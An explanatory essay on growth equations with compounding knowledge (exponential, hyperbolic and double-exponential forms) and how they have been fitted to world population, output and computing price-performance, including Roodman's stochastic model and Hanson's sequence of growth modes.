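# Fitting growth models with compounding information to AI training compute and cost trends

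## Growth equations in which knowledge adds to its own growth

Growth models with compounding information describe quantities that grow faster as they get bigger, because what people already know helps them find out more. Economists built such models to explain the very long record of population and output. Technology forecasters later fitted similar curves to the speed and price of computers, and researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems have begun to do some of the work of improving AI. The equations need only a little calculus, but it is harder to tell whether the records of AI computation and its cost are long and clean enough to show compounding, and of what kind.

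### Why ideas compound

Compounding information is a stock of knowledge or recorded information that raises the rate at which people or machines produce more of it. Ideas can do this, unlike most inputs, because any number of people can use one idea at the same time, which economists call nonrivalry. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) illustrates this with a spreadsheet. Raising the productivity of a million workers by giving each of them a computer takes a million computers, but the spreadsheet program has to be written only once.

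Production has increasing returns because ideas can be reused. A firm can double its output by building a second factory with the same land, machines and staff as the first, and it can use the same blueprint for both. Doubling everything except the ideas therefore doubles output, and improving the ideas as well more than doubles it. Income per person then depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per person.

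Nonrivalry also makes size matter. If two colonies of bacteria each grow at 2 per cent an hour, the two together grow at 2 per cent an hour, and neither needs the other. Human groups copy each other's innovations, so a larger population has more to copy from. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued along these lines in 1960 and wrote down an equation for world population. In the notation of Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, it reads:

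dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the system (population, output, computing speed), t is time and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B, so each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. Roodman calls B the scale effect.

### Three shapes of growth

With B = 0 the growth rate is s at every size, and the solution is an exponential,

y(t) = y₀·e^(st)

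where y₀ is the starting value. It doubles every (ln 2)/s years, for ever.

With B above 0 the quantity y^(−B) falls at the constant rate s·B, which makes the equation easy to solve:

y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s·B·t)^(−1/B)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t_c = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), where y goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, and t_c is its pole. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A hyperbola can still be a useful model well before the pole, just as an exponential is often a good model of the early part of an S-shaped curve. At some point before t_c, a factor missing from the equation must keep growth below what the equation predicts.

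B can also be negative. Growth then falls behind any exponential: B = −½, for instance, gives a quadratic.

From this equation alone one might conclude that anything faster than an exponential must have a pole. That is an accident of using powers of y. Ord takes the general rule dy/dt = f(y) and asks how long y needs to climb from y₀ to infinity. Each small step dy takes a time dy/f(y), so the total is the integral of 1/f(y) from y₀ upwards. If the integral is finite there is a pole. For f(y) = s·y^(1+B) with B above 0, it is finite. For

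dy/dt = k·y·log y

the integral is log(log y)/k, which grows absurdly slowly but has no upper limit, so the climb takes for ever. The solution, for a starting value above 1, is

y(t) = y₀^(e^(kt))

This is a double exponential, meaning that log y itself grows exponentially. Ord suggests that the form would arise if y were the number of researchers and weak spillovers between them made each one's contribution rise with the logarithm of y. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each gives the rule y·log y. Roodman points out that an economic model of population and technology published by Ronald Lee in 1988 also has double exponentials as its solutions. Ray Kurzweil favoured the form for computing.

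The three example curves below show how the shapes differ in data. Each starts at y = 2 and takes 50 years to double for the first time, which gives s = 0.0139 for the exponential, k = 0.0139 for the double exponential, and s = 0.005 for a hyperbola with B = 1.

| Doubling | Exponential (years) | Double exponential (years) | Hyperbola, B = 1 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 to 8 | 50 | 29.2 | 25 |
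| 8 to 16 | 50 | 20.8 | 12.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 50 | 16.1 | 6.3 |
| 32 to 64 | 50 | 13.2 | 3.1 |
| Total time to reach 64 | 250 | 129 | 97 |

The hyperbola has its pole at year 100, so every doubling after the fifth occurs in roughly the last three years before it. The double exponential takes about 173 years for ten doublings and nearly 500 for a thousand.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a constant fraction, 2^(−B), of the time the previous one took. In double exponential growth, that fraction rises towards one (0.58, then 0.71, then 0.78), so the doublings keep getting shorter, but by less each time. Plotted against time, the current doubling time of a hyperbola falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the pole, while that of a double exponential shrinks by a constant percentage each year and never reaches zero.

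This test is hard to apply to real data. A hyperbola with B = 0.77 would reproduce the first two doublings of the double exponential, 50 years and then 29, and miss the third by less than four years, which is less than the noise in real series. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted hyperbolas, double exponentials and two-piece exponentials to six long records of storage, bandwidth and computing speed. They could reject the simple exponential in all six, but they could not choose among the other curves, which nearly coincided over the years with data and diverged widely when extended.

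A rising growth rate does not by itself show that a quantity will become infinite in finite time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), which eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every finite time.

Continuous equations also overstate the case for a pole. Much real feedback happens in rounds, as when somebody designs a machine, builds it, and only then uses it to design the next. If every round takes the same time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no pole can occur. Ord shows that the rule "add the square of the present size", which gives a hyperbola in continuous time, gives a double exponential in rounds of fixed length. A pole would require the rounds to shorten towards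 zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.

### The knowledge production function

Roodman's equation puts everything into y. To keep knowledge apart from the people who make it, economists use a knowledge production function, which in the form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge, which in practice means some measure of productivity or efficiency.
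- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that sets how productive a researcher is.
- λ measures what happens when more people work at once. With λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. Below 1 they duplicate each other's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A grows, the fishing-out effect. With β = 0, a given research force produces the same percentage improvement every year.

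The exponent on A combines two opposing effects. When β is between 0 and 1, the exponent is positive, so a larger stock of knowledge increases the absolute rate at which new knowledge is produced. But if L is constant, the percentage growth rate still falls, and A eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/β). Knowledge can therefore compound, in the sense defined above, while growing much more slowly than an exponential. When β is above 1, the absolute gains also shrink.

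Exponential growth can nevertheless come out of this equation if the research force keeps growing. Divide both sides by A to get the growth rate of knowledge, g = δ·L^λ·A^(−β). For g to stay constant, the rise in L^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly. If L grows at rate n, then L^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at βg. Setting them equal gives

g = λn/β

If λ = 1, β = 2 and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year, knowledge (A) grows by 2 per cent a year indefinitely, although each doubling of A quadruples the number of researchers needed to maintain that rate.

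Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, fits this description. Jones reports that chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. With λ = 1, that implies β of about 0.2, so each doubling of density took roughly 15 per cent more research effort than the last. Ideas also get harder to find in the American economy as a whole, but much faster. Jones gets β of about 3 there, so each doubling of productivity raises the required effort eightfold.

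*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) focuses on the ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort. It equals the growth rate of knowledge divided by the growth rate of effort once both rates are constant.

So far, L has grown for reasons outside the equation. If growth in A also raises L, B can turn positive. For most of history this happened through population, because better technology fed more people and some of them had ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, model a modern version in which machines can replace workers, so an economy can use its output to buy more of every input. Using the American estimate of λ/β, about 0.32, they find hyperbolic growth as long as the returns to capital have an exponent above 0.68, where an exponent of 1 would mean that doubling the machines doubles output. Ideas still get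 harder to find in their model, but output grows fast enough to fund the extra research effort.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, classify such cases by the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. This is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when A rises by 1 per cent, counting every channel through which A acts and holding outside inputs constant. If the elasticity is below one, the growth rate of A falls towards zero. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if it is above one, the growth rate rises. When AI systems supply all the research labour and the amount of computing is constant, this elasticity is 1 + λ − β.

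### A key to the notation

Authors write the same exponent in different ways, and the same letter for different things. λ and r are the worst offenders.

| Source | Symbol | Meaning in the notation above |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | B | the scale effect: growth rate = s·y^B |
| Ord | r | 1 + B |
| Cunningham and colleagues | total elasticity | 1 + B |
| Nagy and colleagues | λ | −B, and unrelated to the λ of the knowledge production function |
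| Nagy and colleagues | β | the constant s, and unrelated to fishing out |
| Jones | φ | 1 − β |
| Erdil and colleagues | r | λ/β, and not Ord's r |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | φ | β |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | β | the exponent on capital |

Nagy and colleagues take λ from the Box-Cox transformation, a standard statistical method for straightening a curve by raising the data to a power. Their trend is y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ). Differentiating it gives dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ), which is Roodman's equation with B = −λ. A negative λ in their results therefore means hyperbolic growth.

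### Training compute and three kinds of cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It has a true zero, and "twice as much" has a definite meaning, which is not the case for most measures of what a model can do.

Writers use "cost" to mean at least three things. The cost of a frontier training run is what a developer pays to train one of the largest models of its day. The price of an operation is what a buyer pays for a unit of computation, whatever it is for. Erdil and Besiroglu, for example, put machine learning hardware at around 2 × 10^18 operations a year for each dollar of equipment, and converting that into a price per operation also requires guessing how many years the equipment lasts. The price of a fixed capability is the cost of training a model that reaches a set level of performance.

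The cost of the run is the number of operations it uses times the price per operation. The cost of the fixed capability is the number of operations that the best current methods need to reach it, times the same price. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the number of operations needed to reach the fixed capability. They give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and report that better methods cut the training needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

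Suppose that over some period the price of an operation halves, the largest training run comes to use ten times as many operations, and better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a tenth. The largest run then costs five times as much, while reaching a given capability costs a twentieth as much. AI can therefore be getting more expensive or cheaper over the same period, depending on which of these costs is measured.

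The choice of series matters a good deal when testing for compounding information. Algorithmic efficiency and the price of an operation depend fairly directly on what engineers know. Training compute equals spending divided by the price of an operation, so it can grow rapidly just because investors provide more money, without any contribution from accumulated knowledge.

### Fitting a curve and estimating a mechanism

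The simplest way to use a growth equation is to solve it and fit the solution to the data. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot did this with 2,000 years of population figures. Roodman thinks they probably chose the date of the pole somewhat informally. Once that date is set, the fit is easy, because the logarithm of y plotted against the logarithm of the time left to the pole is a straight line with slope −1/B. The method needs a series of dates and levels. In its simplest form, it treats each deviation from the curve as independent, although a plague that kills a third of the population also holds back growth for generations.

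In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer instead estimated the equation of motion, using the level at the start of each interval to explain growth until the next observation. This treats each data point as a new test, given the previous one. Roodman objects that random shocks also occur within the intervals, that the nonlinear equation magnifies them, and that an error term added at the end will probably make extreme outcomes look too rare. His own model lets a shock at any moment affect everything that comes later.

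Kremer and Roodman both estimate B from the history of y alone, so B summarises how growth varied with size but does not explain why. Better statistics do not solve this problem. Under Moore's law, for example, chip density grew at a steady 35 per cent, but sustaining that rate took 18 times the research effort by the end. Somebody who had only the chip densities would fit an exponential, get B = 0, and might well wrongly conclude that chip design improves itself at a constant rate. An exponential series fits β = 0 with constant research effort exactly as well as it fits a positive β with growing effort.

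Estimating the mechanism therefore requires separate measures of research effort and knowledge, and Erdil and colleagues are pessimistic about how often that works. When both series grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio λ/β. It is also often unclear whose effort to count. For computer chess, one could count the handful of people who write the leading programs or every researcher in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. The economists who produced the Moore's law estimate also wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they could not assemble a matching series for research effort.

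Erdil and colleagues propose as a minimum standard that a measure of research effort should improve on a model with λ = 0, in which effort has no effect on progress. They report that frequently no available measure does. This probably means that the series are too short, too smooth or too badly matched to show the effect of research, rather than that research is useless. Even so, an estimate of β based on such data does not deserve much trust.

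The output is no easier to measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the usual player rating, but Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning. Ord notes that the same history is exponential when measured by the odds themselves. Any estimate of B therefore depends on the choice of scale. Taking the logarithm doesn't remove a pole, because if a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. But whether there is a pole depends on f(y) as y grows without limit, including at sizes nobody has observed, and faster growth at one size can make up for slow growth at another. Ord concludes that no finite stretch of data can confirm a pole or rule one out without an assumption about the form of the equation.

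## World output since 10,000 BCE

The longest record anyone has fitted with these equations is that of human population and output. Estimates go back 12,000 years, and others that involve much more guesswork go back a million. Growth sped up so much over that time that no single exponential comes close to fitting the data. Researchers disagree about whether one feedback between people, ideas and output explains the whole acceleration, or whether growth sped up in a few separate jumps.

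### A pole in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from biology. In ordinary population models growth slows as numbers rise, because fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food. The three University of Illinois engineers supposed that creatures able to communicate might do the opposite. They can form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at finding food and avoiding danger. So they let the growth rate rise with population N, which leads to the hyperbola

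N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until the pole, K is a constant and k equals 1/B.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) uses 24 published estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, excluding any that seemed to be copies of others. It models population as K divided by the years remaining until a pole, with those years raised to the power k. Least squares gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, so B was almost exactly 1, and put the pole at 2026.87 ± 5.5 years (the central estimate is Friday 13 November 2026). K was 179 billion. Because k is so close to 1, population is approximately 179 billion divided by the years remaining, and the next doubling takes about half of those years. The typical error was 7 per cent.

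The date was partly a joke, but the formula fit the data well enough to take seriously. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the population evidence of his own day, could have located the pole to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The formula does worse when extrapolated backward, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

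The table compares the formula's predictions with what happened next. The recorded populations up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), and the rounded figure for 2000 comes from DeLong (1998). The growth rates are averages for the decade that begins in the year shown.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Formula's growth (% a year) | Recorded growth (% a year) |
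|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | about 1.2 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6 | | |

Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and the pole. Anyone who checked only the population level would have thought the model a success for more than thirty years. The failure was visible much sooner in the growth rate, which peaked in 1968 and was well below the formula's rate during the 1980s. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion people for early October 2026, while the actual number is a little over 8 billion.

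### From people to ideas and back

Von Foerster's coalition was a metaphor. Kremer, building on a model by the demographer Ronald Lee, replaced it with two economic assumptions.

In the Malthusian model, land is fixed, so a larger population means less income per person. Income per person is A·p^(α−1), where A is technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Population grows until income per person falls to a constant level. Population is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so better technology increases population rather than income per person.

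The second assumption is that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Because everyone can use each invention, technology grows at a rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Together, the two assumptions imply that population grows at the rate g·p/(1−α), which is proportional to population itself, so population follows a hyperbola with B = 1.

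Kremer then lets ideas get harder to find. In the notation of the knowledge production function, his result becomes

B = 1 − (1−α)·β

Here 1−α is the share of output that goes to landowners. If that share is a third and every invention adds the same absolute amount to technology (β = 1), B is two-thirds. If the share is a tenth, as it might be once the model includes capital, B is 0.9. Because the growing population supplies more inventors, growth stays hyperbolic even under quite severe fishing out, although the exponent drops below 1.

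To test this, Kremer compiled population figures back to a million BCE. Roodman reports an estimate of B = 1.22 (standard error 0.112) for the series up to 1960, and cites 1.03 from another version in the same set of results. Kremer also used a test that does not rely on the time trend. Among societies with no possibility of technological contact, those that started with larger populations later had faster growth in both technology and population. There are very few such societies, but comparing them provides evidence about the mechanism, which fitting a curve to one series cannot do.

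### Putting chance inside the equation

Kremer uses nonlinear least squares, which finds the parameters that leave the smallest errors, with one error for each interval. Roodman objects that shocks also occur within the intervals, so no single process could have generated data with one error per interval.

If history moves in five-year steps, each with growth of s·y^B plus a shock, then a plague in the first step leaves fewer people to invent things in the second. Growth over ten years therefore includes the first shock twice, directly and through its effect on y, so it does not follow the five-year formula with a longer step. Yet least squares applies the same formula to every gap in the record, whether it lasts ten years or five thousand, so its assumption about errors can hold for at most one gap length.

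His alternative is a stochastic differential equation, which lets chance act at every instant:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

- Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.
- s·Y^(1+B) is reinvestment. People put part of their output into things that raise later output, and with B above 0 the gain is more than proportional to size.
- δ·Y is depreciation when δ is negative: knowledge gets lost and tools wear out.
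- dW is a tiny random step, independent of everything before it, and σ sets how large the shocks are.

Because growth depends on Y, a lucky century can bring forward everything that follows it.

Without the random term, the equation has a tipping point at Y = (−δ/s)^(1/B). An economy below that size decays because depreciation outweighs reinvestment, while one above it grows toward infinite output in finite time. With random shocks, an economy that starts on either side can meet either outcome.

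The square root is there for convenience. With it, the substitution X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that financial economists already use for interest rates, and whose probability distribution has an exact formula. Output becomes infinite when X reaches zero, so one can calculate the chance of an explosion by any date. However, B then governs the size of the shocks as well as the speed of growth. The model makes the variance of the growth rate rise with Y^B, in step with growth from reinvestment, even if it did not do so historically. Roodman concedes that this may distort the estimate of how random economic history has been.

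He also tested both methods on artificial histories generated by his equation. His method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, compared with 0.136 for least squares. A method suited to a model should be more precise on data from that model, so this test measures the gain in precision if the equation is true but cannot show that the equation is true.

### Twelve thousand years of estimates

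Roodman's series for world output runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It begins with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion, and ends at $73.6 trillion. Roodman dated the paper June 2020 but did not post it to the arXiv preprint server until May 2026.

Very little of the early data comes from measurement. The population figures come mainly from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978, and the incomes from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose first world figures are for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Between those dates, Roodman assumes income per head rose and fell with population, so world income per head in his series falls from $551 to $541 after the Black Death, although historians think Europe's survivors became richer.

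Published population series rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but this agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy because their compilers borrowed from one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. A model that fits both series has therefore passed roughly one independent test. Roodman allows for the uncertainty by giving the most ancient observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

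DeLong constructed the main alternative series differently. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per head was about $1,165 higher for each extra percentage point of population growth, and he used that relation to infer earlier incomes from earlier population growth. This complicates studies of how growth depends on the size of the economy, because his estimates of size partly depend on population growth.

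### An explosion around 2047

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, starting from 2019 output, half of the possible futures reach infinity by 2047, and the 95 per cent range for that median year is plus or minus 16 years. The probability in the model that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69.

That last number is conditional on the equation being right, and the ways the equation could be wrong matter far more. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make the explosion merely possible, but it remained almost inevitable. By 2019 the economy was so far above the tipping point that no plausible run of bad luck in the model could bring it back below.

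The exponent and the date change only moderately with the choice of data:

| Data | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one observation per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.552 | 2047 |
| The same, with ancient output much lower | 0.492 | 2050 |
| The same, with ancient output much higher | 0.616 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.629 | 2041 |
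| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.518 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |

The sixth row counts most against the forecast. With data up to 2000, the median predicted explosion was 31 years away. With 19 more years of data, it was still 28 years away, so the predicted date had moved 16 years later. The date predicted from DeLong's series has already passed.

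The same problem appears in growth rates. A plain hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a pole in 2047 passes close to actual output in 2019, but its growth rate in that year is 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 per cent a year. The curve also implies a rise of about 70 per cent between 2019 and 2026, but the world economy shrank in 2020 and has grown far more slowly than that since.

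In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language account of the work, Roodman (2020) describes a fairer test than fitting all the data at once. For each observation, he refits the model using only earlier data, simulates many continuations and finds the actual figure's percentile among them. Output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 are also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then include the early industrial revolution. All four observations since 1990 are low. If the equation were correct, high and low results would come in no particular order, but growth was faster than the model predicted for a century and then slower for decades.

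If the series is extended back to a million BCE, most simulated histories never escape decay, and the model gives humanity only about a 2 per cent chance of having taken off. Roodman considers the reply that only histories with a takeoff would contain people studying growth, but he also accepts that the model is surely incomplete. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, well after the emergence of language. The equation fails outright for income per head, because the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

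### Why steady growth needs an outside push

Most economists would reject the hyperbola because rich countries have grown steadily for two centuries. Roodman argues on theoretical grounds that steady growth is harder to explain than it looks.

His model has several inputs, such as technology, capital, population and skills. Output is a product of powers of the inputs, and people reinvest some of it in each of them. Apart from depreciation, each input's growth rate is then also a product of powers of the inputs. That growth rate stays constant only if the growth rates of all the inputs, each multiplied by its power in the product, add up to zero. With four inputs, there are four such conditions on four growth rates. Unless some of the conditions are redundant, they all hold only when every growth rate is zero, and even that balance is normally unstable. An economy whose inputs all depend on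 one another therefore tends to shrink or accelerate.

If one input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, there is one fewer condition to meet, and the other inputs can settle into steady growth around it. The formula g = λn/β is an example, since it does not explain n, the growth rate of the research force. The standard growth model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s likewise has steady growth because they assumed it.

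Growth can remain unstable even if new ideas become harder to find. In Roodman's example, the instability persists unless a 1 per cent rise in technology cuts the absolute gain from a given research budget by more than 9 per cent. He estimates the recent American figure at about 3 per cent.

The result depends on strong assumptions, though. The model assumes that people reinvest by fixed rules no matter how the world changes, and that nothing runs out. When Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources faster than they recover, output took off as before, then the resources collapsed and output fell to zero. So a system can grow explosively over the period that history covers without ever approaching infinity.

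The theory also doesn't account for the American record. Income per head in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Income growth should have risen under a hyperbolic model and fallen under one driven by population growth. Roodman treats its steadiness as a puzzle, perhaps a century-scale pause. His equation is at least as likely to be missing whatever has kept growth steady.

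### Steps instead of a curve

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits the same kind of record with three successive exponential growth modes instead of a hyperbola. In his account, each new mode starts small inside the old economy and becomes visible only when it is large enough to dominate.

Hanson used DeLong's output series with different estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE, and did the same in the revised paper, Hanson (2000). A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. The comparison favours the exponentials because their sum has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three.

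One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed to exist only to smooth the start of industry. Hanson therefore preferred three exponentials joined by the rule

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the old economy, y is the new one and a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. A large a produces a sharp switch, and an a near zero a very slow one. The fitted doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The switch to farming was sharp (a = 2.4) and the switch to industry extremely gradual (a = 0.09), so that industry would overtake the old economy only around 2020.

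This fit also overestimates recent growth, implying a little over 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, when the actual rate was 3.7 per cent. It is no more reassuring about the future than a hyperbola, because each new growth mode has been more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another arrives and the pattern holds, Hanson expects world output to double every week or two. That forecast is a guess, since it generalises from only two or three past transitions.

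Ronald Lee's 1988 model, Kremer's starting point, takes a third approach. It has the same two variables, population and technology, each affecting the growth of the other. But its growth rates depend on the logarithms of the levels, where Kremer uses powers, so it produces double exponentials instead of a hyperbola. Lee offered a theory, not a competing statistical fit, and Roodman credits Kremer alone with applying such a model to data with proper econometrics. The two models describe nearly the same relationship between people and inventions, but whether there is a pole depends on the functional form, and each man chose his because it made the equations solvable.

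### Garfinkel's doubts about the smooth curve

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on drafts of Roodman's paper, has questioned whether the record shows smooth acceleration. He argues that the ancient figures are guesses and that any acceleration in them might come from a few transitions with roughly flat growth between them. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for exponential growth.

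The population figures that Kremer collected fit von Foerster's formula surprisingly well. The last column gives the growth that the formula implies, though the first two rows require extending it well beyond the data it was based on.

| Period | Population (millions) | Recorded growth (% a year) | Von Foerster's formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 5 to 170 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
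| 1–1700 | 170 to 610 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| 1700–1900 | 610 to 1,625 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The growth rate hardly changes between the second and third rows, although the later population was many times larger. Under the formula, the rate would have quadrupled. Both rates are close to the 0.076 per cent a year that corresponds to the 909-year doubling time of Hanson's farming mode. Within those centuries the growth rate rose and fell with no obvious trend, and it was higher in the last thousand years BCE than in the following thirteen hundred.

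Growth certainly sped up. If population had grown as fast in the ten thousand years before the year 1 as it did from then until 1700, it would have multiplied about 1,800-fold. The recorded increase is 43-fold, and no plausible error in the ancient figures could explain the difference. But most of the evidence for acceleration comes from two episodes, one after 5000 BCE and one after 1700, which are consistent with either smooth acceleration or a series of sudden steps.

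Roodman's main reply was that Garfinkel had mostly targeted B = 1, the value that von Foerster and Kremer found. Rejecting that value does not rule out other positive values of B, and any positive B gives accelerating growth and a pole. The reply is correct, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is nine standard errors below 1. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint about the period before 1700, where Garfinkel's interval also included zero. Roodman also argued that almost any curve fits if one doesn't specify how the errors should behave, and that claims about steps deserve the same statistical scrutiny as claims about hyperbolas.

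Roodman and Hanson disagree less on substance than their argument suggests. Roodman accepts that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and his own test on the nineteenth century gives some evidence for this, but he lacks a simple equation that would produce the episodes. Hanson's exponentials describe the steps, but taken literally they imply that the industrial economy was already growing among our ancestors two million years ago, though too small to detect.

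### The loop that lost a link

The population model is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last step stopped holding in the twentieth century. According to UN figures that Roodman cites, women worldwide had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. The growth rate of the world population has halved since peaking at 2.1 per cent in 1968. Demographers call the move from large families to small ones the demographic transition.

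In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback loop between population and technology can break without an outside cause. Population takes time to respond to better technology. While technology improves slowly, this delay hardly matters, because births catch up and income returns to subsistence. Once the loop makes technology improve faster than population can grow, income per head begins to rise. If richer parents then choose to have fewer children, population growth falls just when it would soar under the original equation. One common explanation is that advanced economies reward education, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

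An equation in population alone could not have revealed that higher output would stop leading to more people. It did lead to more people through most of the period used for the fit, so B implicitly included the link from income to births at its old strength. Better statistics on the same series would have given a more precise estimate of a relationship that was about to end. The useful evidence was in birth rates and family incomes in the countries that industrialised first.

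What happened to output is less clear. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay its author labels very speculative, argues that the broken link also ended the acceleration of the world economy around 1960. In this account, extra output now went mainly to machines instead of people, and machines such as tractors cannot invent things. The essay's date of 1961 for population leaving the hyperbola is too early, because both the level and the growth rate of population were above von Foerster's formula for the rest of that decade. Its date for output fits better, as growth in Roodman's fit has fallen further behind expectations at each observation since 1960.

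Still, higher output can lead to more ideas without more births. A richer world sends more people to university and pays more of them to do research, which has probably replaced part of what population growth used to contribute. This effect is limited because the share of people who work as researchers cannot exceed 100%. Slate Star Codex suggests that AI could remove the limit by turning money into researchers directly, which would restore the feedback loop between output and ideas. The population record cannot be used to estimate how strong that link would be, because every inventor in those 12,000 years was human.

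## The price of computation since 1900

Computing has one of the longest performance records of any technology. An adding machine from the 1890s, a relay machine from the Second World War and a modern graphics chip can all do arithmetic, so we can compare their price-performance, measured in calculations per second per thousand inflation-adjusted dollars. Price-performance has risen by a factor of many trillions. Computing is a natural place to look for compounding information because engineers use computers to design new ones. Forecasters have fitted an exponential, a double exponential, a hyperbola and a chain of exponentials to the price-performance record, but they still disagree about which of these the patchy early data can support.

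### Two models of computers that improve computers

The best-known model comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

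Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W, so knowledge and speed both grow exponentially. But the growth in his data was faster than that, so he added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and let them grow at a fixed rate c₄. Now dW/dt = c₂·N·V with N = c₃·e^(c₄t). The growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially, and the solution is a double exponential:

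W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t))

This version is from *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his later book. The 2001 essay has an error at this step. Its exponent contains t², so its growth rate rises only linearly with time.

The feedback between V and W produces the exponential growth in this model, but the acceleration comes from N, which the model does not explain. Kurzweil also argues that better technology makes the economy grow. If this effect is added to the equations by letting N rise with any positive power of V, the double exponential becomes hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time.

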